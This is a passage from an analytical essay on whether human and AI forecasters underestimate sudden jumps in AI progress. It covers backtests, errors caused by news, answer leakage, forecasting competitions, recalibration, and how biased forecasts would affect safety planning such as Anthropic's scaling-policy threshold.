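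The models were still useful for choosing experiments. Under a simple bell-curve model, the idea Opus ranks highest achieves about 70% of the best idea's gain on average. But Opus sometimes got even the direction of a change badly wrong. On the dog-breed task, it predicted that a tenfold stronger penalty against overfitting in part of the training would lower the score by 1.29 units, but the score rose by 1.00.

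These were small programs that had to finish within fifteen minutes, and each change ran only once, so luck affected some of the results. A new way of training leading AI models is a much bigger change than any of these. Predicting it would require judging how well an idea works at a far larger scale, which the experiment didn't test.

### When news makes forecasts worse

An AI forecaster that searches for news can also predict too much change. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets, first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts published before each question was created. They describe three errors that led models to abandon correct answers: definition drift, recency bias and giving too much weight to rumours. Definition drift means misreading a term because of the news, which is unrelated to predicting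 change. A model correctly predicted that applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. With the news excerpts, it interpreted MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered "no".

Recency bias means giving the latest news too much weight compared with longer trends. In one example, a model had to predict whether the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. Without news, it answered "no", because the index was having trouble passing 6,000 and few trading days were left. After reading about record highs and optimistic analysts, it wrongly answered "yes".

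When asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, a model first answered "no", which was correct. It switched to "yes" after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. The headlines were based on rumours, but the question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline.

Reports about AI also contain many rumours, for example that a company will soon release a much better model. An AI forecaster that treated them all as true would expect too many jumps. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports a related error, in which more capable models extrapolated the growth of past epidemics and house prices too far.

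The effect of news depended on the subject.

| Model | Technology, without news | Technology, with news | Finance, without news | Finance, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 52% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 48% | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 64% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 68% | 56% | 60% |

Each subject had only 25 questions, so Claude's drop from 68% to 52% on technology is a difference of four questions. The selected examples illustrate how such errors happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

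The study's Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If it had always given its chosen answer a probability of at least 50%, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. The likely cause is that GPT-4.1 sometimes gave its confidence in "no", which the researchers scored as a probability of "yes".

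### Leaked answers

Backtests can also make a model look better at foreseeing jumps than it is. The selection of questions can reveal an answer even if the model has never read about the event. Suppose a backtest run in December 2026 includes only questions that already have an answer, and one of them is "Will AI solve a Millennium Problem by 2040?" The answer must be "yes", because "no" would not be certain until 2040. A model that knows it is in a backtest could work this out without knowing any mathematics.

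Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one forecasting benchmark gave away their answers in this way. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could already have been confirmed. The same rule would have made CUSP's dates a fairer test. To follow it, CUSP's designers would have needed a list of possible advances from January 2024, including those that hadn't happened by March 2026.

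Questions that researchers write after the fact from news reports have a similar problem, since the news mostly covers things that happened. They can also be too specific for anyone to have thought of in advance. For example, one was about a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

Search tools can leak answers even when they return only old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a December 2018 cutoff, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A search for AI research from 2023 could likewise favour papers that later proved important. A forecaster would then seem to have spotted a breakthrough early because the search engine used later information to rank the results.

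Knowledge cutoffs are not exact either. GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally gave no date when asked when the US and Chinese presidents met that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. That answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had already discussed a November meeting.

### Old knowledge

Missing information can have the opposite effect. A model with too little information about recent progress can underestimate AI even if its reasoning is unbiased.

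Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% at a model's training cutoff and had been rising by ten percentage points a year. A year after the cutoff, someone asks the model what the best score will be in another year.

| What happened after the cutoff | Model's assumption | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains stayed at ten points a year | A year has passed since the cutoff | 40% | 40% |
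| Gains stayed at ten points a year | No time has passed | 30% | 40% |
| Gains doubled to twenty points a year | A year has passed since the cutoff | 40% | 60% |

A model that doesn't account for the time that has passed predicts a score of 30%, which the best system has already reached. A model that has the current date but no data on the new pace of progress predicts a score 20 points too low. Both models correctly extend the trend in the data they have.

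A benchmark's record score can't fall, so forecasts based on an old record will be too low unless they assume enough progress to make up for the gains missing from the model's data. An old share price, by contrast, would make forecasts too high about as often as too low, because share prices can also fall.

Four of the six models in CUSP have cutoffs before September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Even DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, has a cutoff of July 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecaster with an earlier cutoff and no search tool would have information only about the slower progress before then.

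One CUSP question was when an AI system would reach 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, which happened in June 2025. The prompt didn't include the current record, and the benchmark didn't exist at GPT-4o's training cutoff. A prediction later than June 2025 from GPT-4o would therefore be weak evidence that it underestimates jumps.

Adding the latest score to the prompt corrects a model's starting point but not its estimate of how fast scores are rising. The OSWorld question included the record from April 2026, and all six models still gave dates that were too late. A list of past records with their dates would have shown the rate of improvement. If the models had still given late dates on many questions with such a list, outdated knowledge would no longer be a good explanation.

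## Live competitions between AI and human forecasters

In a live competition, forecasters answer before the outcome exists, so a search tool can't find it and nobody can choose questions based on how they turned out. The best AI systems roughly caught up with top human forecasters in these competitions during 2026. Nearly all of that evidence comes from questions that closed within a few months, and very little of it concerns progress in AI.

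### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test with two kinds of yes/no questions. Software generates dataset questions from templates, using data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the superforecasters 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These tests show no clear difference in accuracy, but they don't prove that the accuracy is equal.

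AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Those questions suit language models, which can look up a lot of data and work out base rates quickly. By July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often call for judgment about one-off events.

The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, and today's models answer different questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that this isn't a real contest. Hatch speaks for Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, which has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is sound. Easier questions improve everybody's Brier score, so the institute that runs ForecastBench has to estimate how hard each set was. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with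 superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. It also suggests that models may be copying market prices, since the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that copies the market will score well where the market is accurate. But a planner's question about AI may have no market, and if there is one and it underestimates sudden jumps, the system will too.

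### FutureEval

Metaculus avoids the problem of different questions by giving the same ones to bots and to ten of its professional forecasters. The contest is part of Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), a project that also ranks AI models on a fixed prompt and pays $175,000 a year in prizes to people who build bots. (Hatch points out that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment superforecasters.)

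For each yes/no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the professionals gave the outcome 50% and the bots gave it 45%, the bots score −10.5. Each team's forecast combines those of its ten members, and Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on other questions.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
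|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it about 0.25% less.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap between bots and professionals, meaning that equally skilled teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time by luck. But the same figure implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.5 to +6, so the bots could be somewhat worse or somewhat better than the professionals.

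In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and in summer four did. The bots had only 90 minutes to answer each question, while the professionals had three days and could read one another's forecasts and comments.

In spring, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions (+3.47) and worse on yes/no questions (−2.51). Questions about how far AI will advance are numerical, so this result is mildly encouraging, but Metaculus warns against relying on such small samples.

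### The Metaculus Cup and its limits

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots and has about fifty questions a season. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 cup and a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first, on 20 August. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time an AI had won.

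Rankings in the cup depend on how many questions a forecaster answers as well as on accuracy. In spring, one of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But it also placed 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

These contests don't include conditional forecasts, which planners often need. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance that AI passes some benchmark if a government limits the computing power used for training. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems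 were still behind top superforecasters.

### What short questions reward

The spring FutureEval questions all resolved between January and May 2026. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. In the simple model with a 10% chance of a jump in AI each year, a four-month season has a 3.5% chance of containing one. Developers would have to compete for about twenty seasons, or nearly seven years, to have a 50% chance of seeing a jump.

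Many developers also test changes in MiniBench, a smaller contest that Metaculus runs every two weeks. The chance of a jump in any two-week period is 0.4%, so a developer who keeps the changes that improved a bot's last score will learn almost entirely from periods without a jump.

Under a logarithmic score such as FutureEval's, forecasters can lose many points by giving a low probability to a jump that then happens. Suppose the bots give a breakthrough a 5% chance and the professionals give it 20%. The bots would score 17 points more than the professionals if it doesn't happen and 139 fewer if it does. On average, the bots would score higher whenever the true chance is below 11%. But a single loss of 139 points, spread over spring's 99 shared questions, would lower the bots' average relative to the professionals' by 1.4 points. That is more than the gap between the teams that season, so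 one question about a breakthrough could have decided which team looked better.

### Base rates and caps

Metaculus (2026) surveyed people who had built bots for its autumn 2025 tournament and received 39 responses, 29 of them from prize winners. Among the winners, bots that explicitly calculated base rates tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.38), as did bots that kept their probabilities within set limits, such as 3% to 97% (0.48).

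In its next survey, in spring 2026, Metaculus found almost no correlation between either habit and performance among about forty bots (0.02 for base rates and −0.03 for caps). None of the 33 features it examined was significant after a correction for testing so many at once. The earlier correlations were uncertain enough that both surveys are consistent with a weak benefit. Newer models may also do these things without special instructions, in which case builders' answers would no longer distinguish good bots from bad ones.

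Both habits make sense on ordinary questions, because most yes/no questions resolve "no" and using a base rate stops a forecaster from treating every dramatic news story as a sign of change. De Neufville thinks the main advantage of AI systems is that they can research in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's agent, for instance, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question in the cup. This advantage shrinks when there is little relevant history for the agent to read.

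The Millennium Problems show how the routine can go wrong. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that a foundation offered a million dollars for each of seven problems in 2000, and that Grigori Perelman solved one of them. One solution in 26 years, counting those by humans, is a rate of about 4% a year, or 2% for half a year. A forecaster who started from that rate in mid-2026 could have more than doubled it to account for recent AI progress and still given AI only a 5% chance of solving one by December. A forecaster who started from the famous problems AI had attempted in 2026 would have begun with a higher figure, because AI had resolved the unit distance conjecture in May.

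Caps protect a bot from its mistakes. It may misread a question or rely on an old news story, and then give 0.5% to something that happens. Compared with a forecast of 0.5%, a floor of 3% loses 2.5 points each time the event doesn't happen and gains 179 points when it does. The floor therefore raises the bot's average score if events the bot puts at 0.5% happen more than 1.4% of the time. A bot that makes a serious mistake on one question in fifty would gain from it.

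A floor also helps with neglected jumps, but only by accident. If the true chance of a jump is 10% and the bot would have given 0.5%, the floor raises the forecast to 3%, still less than a third of the true chance. If the bot would have given 4%, the floor has no effect. A planner also can't tell whether a 3% forecast reflects a real judgment or only the floor. If the forecasts for jumps of at least three, ten and thirty extra years of progress are all 3%, they imply that any jump of at least three years would be a jump of at least thirty years.

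### Recalibration

Many systems adjust their final probabilities with a formula fitted to past results. The usual one, Platt scaling, is

ln(new odds) = a × ln(old odds) + b.

Forecasts become more extreme if a is above 1 and less extreme if it is below 1, while b shifts all forecasts toward "yes" or all toward "no". For instance, raising the odds to the power 1.5 is the case where a is 1.5 and b is 0.

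| Original forecast | a = 1.5, b = 0 | a = 0.8, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 11% | 25% |

The value of *a* is above 1 for models that hedge toward 50% and below 1 for overconfident models. If a model has given too much probability to "yes", as the three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* did, *b* is negative. With *a* at 1, a *b* of −0.3 lowers a 5% forecast to just under 4%.

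In two Metaculus tournaments, recalibration improved bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by an average of 0.016, a useful gain. But the recalibration formula adjusts every 5% forecast by the same amount. If a system's 5% forecasts about elections come true 1% of the time and its 5% forecasts about AI breakthroughs come true 15% of the time, a formula fitted mostly to elections will lower the AI forecasts when it should raise them.

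More recent bots may need less of this correction. In the spring 2026 survey, bots that made their forecasts more extreme tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.30), though this too could be chance. The order of the steps also matters. Making a 5% forecast more extreme with a at 1.5 lowers it to 1.2%, and a 3% floor applied afterwards raises it to 3%.

### The 5% forecast

The best-known example of AI forecasters missing a jump comes from Alexander, who reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September.

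Alexander doesn't link a source for the 5%, name the forecasters or give the wording of the question. For other failures he links Todd's review, which scores human forecasts. It includes Todd's own estimate of a 7% chance by December 2027 and the AI researchers' much later date, but neither can be the source of the 5%. So there is no way to check whether several AI systems arrived at the number independently or stayed close to a human forecast they had read.

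Whether the 5% forecast was too low or too high could depend on the question's exact wording. If the question was whether AI would solve a problem, it should resolve "yes". If it was whether anyone would receive a prize for an AI solution in 2026, 5% may have been too high. OpenAI said that it would not seek the prize, and Daily Baltic reported in December that the prizes for the problems AI had helped to solve were still unclaimed.

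If the forecasters gave 5% around the middle of the year, that implies a rate of nearly 10% a year. A median of thirty years, like the researchers' in December 2024, implies about 2.3% a year if the chance is constant. The forecasters' estimate was therefore much higher than the researchers' earlier one, though still too low.

Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. The way critics find failed forecasts supports this view. Suppose forecasters made twenty separate forecasts of 5% about AI, and critics later picked out whichever one had failed. If the forecasters were perfectly calibrated, there would be a 64% chance of at least one failure. If the true chance of each event were 25%, there would be a 99.7% chance. At least one failure is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under biased forecasts as under good ones, whereas the failure of a single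 forecast chosen in advance would be five times as likely.

The solution also depended on a company's decision to make a very large attempt, and outsiders couldn't see that decision. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, roughly a century of agent time, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. A forecaster in June might have judged the models' ability correctly without knowing that a company would make such an attempt within weeks.

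However, the 5% forecast was probably too low, because AI solved more than one of the problems within a few months. A lucky success on Navier–Stokes would not have made a proof of the Riemann hypothesis more likely, so the series of results suggests that models were already close to the necessary ability in the summer.

Alexander's broader claim, that top human and AI forecasters underestimate AI every year, rests mainly on the record of human forecasters. Metaculus's professionals still beat the best bots by 20 points in mid-2025. The best AI forecasters have matched the best humans for less than a year, which is too short to show a yearly pattern.

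### Scores on AI questions alone

FutureEval includes questions about AI, and separate scores for them would be the most direct evidence available. Metaculus's spring report gives scores by type of question, such as numerical or yes/no, but not by subject. Several of its example questions are about AI companies but not about AI's abilities. One was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May (it was), and a forecaster could do well on it by following a legal dispute.

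Separate scores for AI questions from one season would be too imprecise to settle much. If ten of spring's 99 shared questions had been about AI, the 95% interval for the gap on those ten would have been about plus or minus 13 points, so a gap larger than the one in late 2024 could have gone undetected.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares three commercial AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, with experts and the Metaculus community, and sets out probabilities and the reasoning behind them. Bright Line Watch studies the health of American democracy, so this comparison is a poor test of forecasts about AI. Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, while some of FutureSearch's date from as late as 27 July, which gave FutureSearch up to six more weeks of news. A fair ranking by accuracy would have to allow for this difference.

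The forecasting companies also publish their own live forecasts. Preseen has one on which plan from the report *AI 2040* will most closely resemble what happens, but that question may take many years to resolve. The CUSP study included a shorter-term question about computer-use scores, which has resolved, and all six models expected the result later than it came. These were general models answering a prompt, not the specialised systems that now compete with professionals.

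Too few live AI forecasts about AI's abilities have been resolved and publicly scored to show whether the best systems underestimate jumps. Good results on elections, prices and company filings don't settle the question, because the record contains hardly any cases where expecting a jump would have made a forecast more accurate. In autumn 2026, ForecastBench planned to add quantile questions, which ask for points along a range of possible values. If some of them cover AI benchmarks, they will show how often results exceed the top of the forecasters' ranges.

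## What the error would do to a plan, and how to correct it

Planners can't wait for that record to grow. In November 2026 Anthropic made a safety decision that rested partly on expected AI progress. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet it is to have models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would see without AI's help, provided automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

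Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by 9, so a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the earlier wording was unclear.

On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened in the past.

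Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them because Anthropic redacted them. It is therefore unclear whether people or AI models produced the forecasts.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its public list of planned safety work. These include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't.

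Other documented uses rely on human forecasts or simple trend lines. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 that also covered the risk from near-future models. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) lists extrapolation as one kind of evidence for METR's planned industry-wide assessments. The Forecasting Research Institute offers decision-makers panels of experts and skilled forecasters, along with forecasts of what particular policies would achieve.

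There is little evidence that anyone relies on AI forecasters for such decisions. Alexander says they could quickly come into use in AI policy and grantmaking if they could forecast AI. There seems to be no public case of a government basing an AI policy on a model's forecast of AI progress. Officials may consult these systems without announcing it, since a forecast costs only a few dollars. But for now, we have to use examples to work out the harm a biased AI forecaster would do.

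### When a wrong probability changes the decision

Suppose a safeguard costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100 if AI makes a sudden jump. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 100 times the chance of a jump, so the safeguard is worth buying if that chance is above 5%.

| Forecast | True chance | Decision | Average cost | Average cost with a correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | Do nothing | 10 | 5 |
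| 2% | 4% | Do nothing | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 40% | Buy the safeguard | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 2% | Buy the safeguard | 5 | 2 |

A forecast of 2% when the true chance is 10% doubles the average cost because it leads the planner to skip the safeguard. This error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0064, so a forecaster with an excellent record could still lead a planner to the wrong decision. A forecast of 20% when the true chance is 40% is a larger error in percentage points, but it does no harm here because both figures justify the safeguard.

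The 5% threshold depends on the safeguard. If the safeguard prevented only half the loss, the chance of a jump would have to be above 10% to justify buying it. If it prevented a loss of 500, any chance above 1% would be enough, and even the forecaster who gives 2% would recommend it. Confusing 10% with 2% therefore matters only for safeguards that cost between 2% and 10% of the loss they would prevent.

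### Measures that take time to start

The example assumes that the safeguard works immediately. Suppose instead that it takes 18 months to become ready, that the loss follows soon after a jump, and that the plan covers three years. If each year has a 10% chance of a jump, there is a 12.5% chance that the first jump comes in the second half of the plan, when a safeguard started now would be ready. Starting it now therefore reduces the expected loss by 12.5, at a cost of 5.

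A planner who waits a year for clearer evidence can protect only the last six months of the plan. The chance that the first jump falls in those months is 3.9%, which is no longer enough to justify the safeguard. Waiting until the jump happens saves nothing. But a forecaster who puts the chance of a jump at 2% a year would give a 2.9% chance that the first one comes in the second half of the plan, and would advise against starting the safeguard.

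Anthropic's safety work gives an idea of real lead times. One goal tied to its automated-research threshold was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders who search for them for rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set the goal on 19 February 2026, aimed to reach it by 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026, after seven and a half months.

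The jailbreak system was meant to be finished before Anthropic's models crossed the threshold. It was finished five weeks before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but that may have been too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, twelve weeks before the system was finished. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

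Even people with access to the data couldn't settle whether the threshold had been crossed in July. Zinner reports that Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking it had not been crossed. A plan that waits for an observed doubling may be delayed for months while people argue about whether it has happened.

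Some measures need much less warning. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can do this within days of seeing a worrying result. But such a pause doesn't by itself limit what the company does with its models internally, where a jump in AI research would begin.

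### The cost of false alarms

Expecting too many jumps also costs money. If the true chance of a jump is 2% a year and the forecaster says 10%, the planner spends 5 a year to avoid an average loss of 2 a year, which wastes 30 over a decade.

Correct warnings can look just as bad, because even at a true chance of 10% a year, there is a 73% chance that three years pass without a jump. The planner's superiors may then decide the forecaster is an alarmist and cancel the safeguard, which would raise the average yearly cost from 5 to 10. But three years without a jump are weak evidence that the warnings were wrong, since that outcome is only about 1.3 times as likely at a true chance of 2% a year as at 10%.

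A planner who finds 2% and 10% equally plausible should use the average, 6%. That is just above the 5% threshold that justifies the safeguard in this example. Writing down the threshold in advance would also make it harder to treat one quiet year as proof that the money was wasted.

### Asking several models

Agreement between AI forecasters may provide little reassurance, since the three models in the Metaculus backtest all erred in the same direction. If three forecasters each have a 30% chance of overlooking a coming jump and their errors are independent, all three will overlook it only 2.7% of the time. But if they all rely on the same outdated expert forecast, that figure could be close to 30%.

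Changing the inputs is probably more useful than adding models. A planner could ask for one forecast based on technology in general and another based on AI since 2012. In the earlier example, those two reference classes put the yearly chance of a jump at 1% and 15%, which lead to opposite decisions about the safeguard. The planner would then know that the choice of reference class needs attention. Three models that all gave 2% could have hidden this.

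### Raising every forecast

If forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, the simplest correction is to raise all their forecasts. The survey results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* show how this can go wrong. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts were about 6.5 points too low on average. Adding 6.5 points to each forecast gives the following errors.

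| Benchmark | Original error | Error after adding 6.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 7.1 too high | 13.6 too high |
| FrontierMath | 0.7 too low | 5.8 too high |
| OSWorld | 12.6 too low | 6.1 too low |
| Cybench | 20.0 too low | 13.5 too low |
| Average size of error | 10.1 | 9.8 |

The correction hardly reduces the average error, even though it uses the results it is supposed to predict. It also worsens the FrontierMath forecast, which was almost exactly right, and nearly doubles the error on SWE-Bench Verified. A recalibration formula fitted to all of a forecaster's questions has a similar weakness. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or hospitals would lose even more accuracy, because many of them have predicted those effects too early. A better correction has to address why a particular forecast is wrong.

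### Ranges and separate probabilities for a jump

A median leaves out most of what the planner in these examples needs to know. Suppose the loss occurs if a benchmark score passes 60%. The safeguard is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 5%, so the planner should buy it whenever the forecaster's 95th percentile is above 60%. In the first section's example, allowing for a possible jump raised the chance of passing 60% from about 0.5% to about 14% but hardly changed the median.

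Asking for a range doesn't guarantee a good one. The forecasters Steinhardt recruited in 2021 gave full distributions, and the results still fell far out in the tail of those distributions. But a planner can at least count how often results exceed the top of the range.

Forecasters can also give the probability of a jump as a separate number. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast. This meant that, at some point before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. The median answer was 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters.

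Both answers are above 5%, so the planner in the example would buy the safeguard whichever group was right. The groups differed far more on whether fast progress would do damage. Experts gave each of four extreme events a median chance above 18%, while superforecasters put each below 0.5%. The events included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

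A planner therefore needs to estimate both the probability of a jump and the probability of a loss if a jump happens. If these are 10% and 30%, the chance of a loss is 3%, and a safeguard that costs 5 isn't worth buying. Part of the disagreement was about what the question implied. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split.

The pilot is too small to establish the right figures, and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. It also didn't test whether stating the chance of a jump separately makes forecasts more accurate. To avoid counting jumps twice, the forecaster should state which past gains the trend already includes before adding anything for new jumps.

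### Current data and better scales

Giving the forecaster the latest scores is probably the easiest correction, and good evidence supports it for short-range forecasts. An outdated record explained nearly all of the expert panel's error on FrontierMath for 2025.

A single up-to-date number isn't enough for longer forecasts because it doesn't show how fast scores are rising. A planner should therefore supply a dated list of past records and check the starting figures independently.

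Extending the FrontierMath trend in log-odds gave a forecast that was far too high for 2025 and one that was about right for 2026, so using this method for every forecast would replace some underestimates with overestimates. A planner could ask for both a straight-line and a log-odds extrapolation. A forecast range that leaves out either figure is probably too narrow, unless the forecaster has a good reason to reject one of the scales.

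Both corrections help forecasters predict accelerations and thresholds that steady progress will cross, which account for most of the recent errors in AI forecasts. Neither can predict a jump that the data shows no sign of.

### Conditional questions

The METR pilot also included conditional questions to find out what evidence would change people's minds. The superforecasters' median chance of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18% when they were asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%.

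METR correctly concludes that seeing AI reach this level would settle most of the disagreement, but AI may fall short. Suppose a superforecaster with the median views gives AI a 30% chance of reaching it. To be consistent, that person must put the chance of an acceleration at about 4% if AI falls short, since 0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 4% is about 8%. An expert with the median views would stay near 20%, so the two would be further apart than before.

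Many participants already expected AI to beat people by 2027 on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day. Learning that it had done so would therefore change their forecasts very little.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for more informative questions. They asked 21 experts and 3 superforecasters which plausible events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of that chance would change if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is high when the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot.

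They compared 13 of the new questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform ones (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but this difference could have been due to chance.

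The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The next was whether AI systems would exclude many people from basic services or rights, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year. A forecaster could learn a lot about extinction risk from such events, but they are useless as a trigger for an 18-month safeguard because much of the harm would already have happened. The experts preferred questions about AI's capabilities and whether developers had aligned it with human intentions. Those questions might give more warning, although the evidence that the groups differed in this preference is weak.

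The method also takes a lot of work, though McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could make the interviews and question-writing easier. Only eight people rated the questions. They estimated how they would change their minds, and nobody can check those estimates until the first questions resolve in 2030.

Conditional forecasts can mislead a planner who wants to know what a policy would achieve. Alexander explains that "if A happens, how likely is B?" is a different question from "does A cause B?". Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that a jump has a 20% chance in the fast case and a 4% chance in the slow one. A cap on computing power would cut each chance by a quarter, to 15% and 3%. If governments impose the cap in 60% of fast cases but only 20% of slow ones, the chance of a jump is 12% with a cap and about 9% without. A planner could wrongly conclude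 that caps cause jumps, when the chance is higher with a cap only because governments impose caps mostly when progress is already fast.

One remedy is to ask about fast and slow progress separately. Ten two-way variables like this have 1,024 combinations, which a person would struggle to work through but an AI forecaster could. At least one company tries something like this, though no studies show how well it works. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Success there would be encouraging, but researchers can't replay AI policy decisions to check forecasts about them.

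Two people can also answer differently because they imagine different circumstances behind the same condition. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes this point about the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier work on AI risk. One person may picture a cap that every major country enforces, and another a cap that exists only on paper. AI forecasters did poorly in the institute's test of conditional questions, so for now their answers are better used to suggest what to watch than to choose between policies.

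### Early-warning indicators

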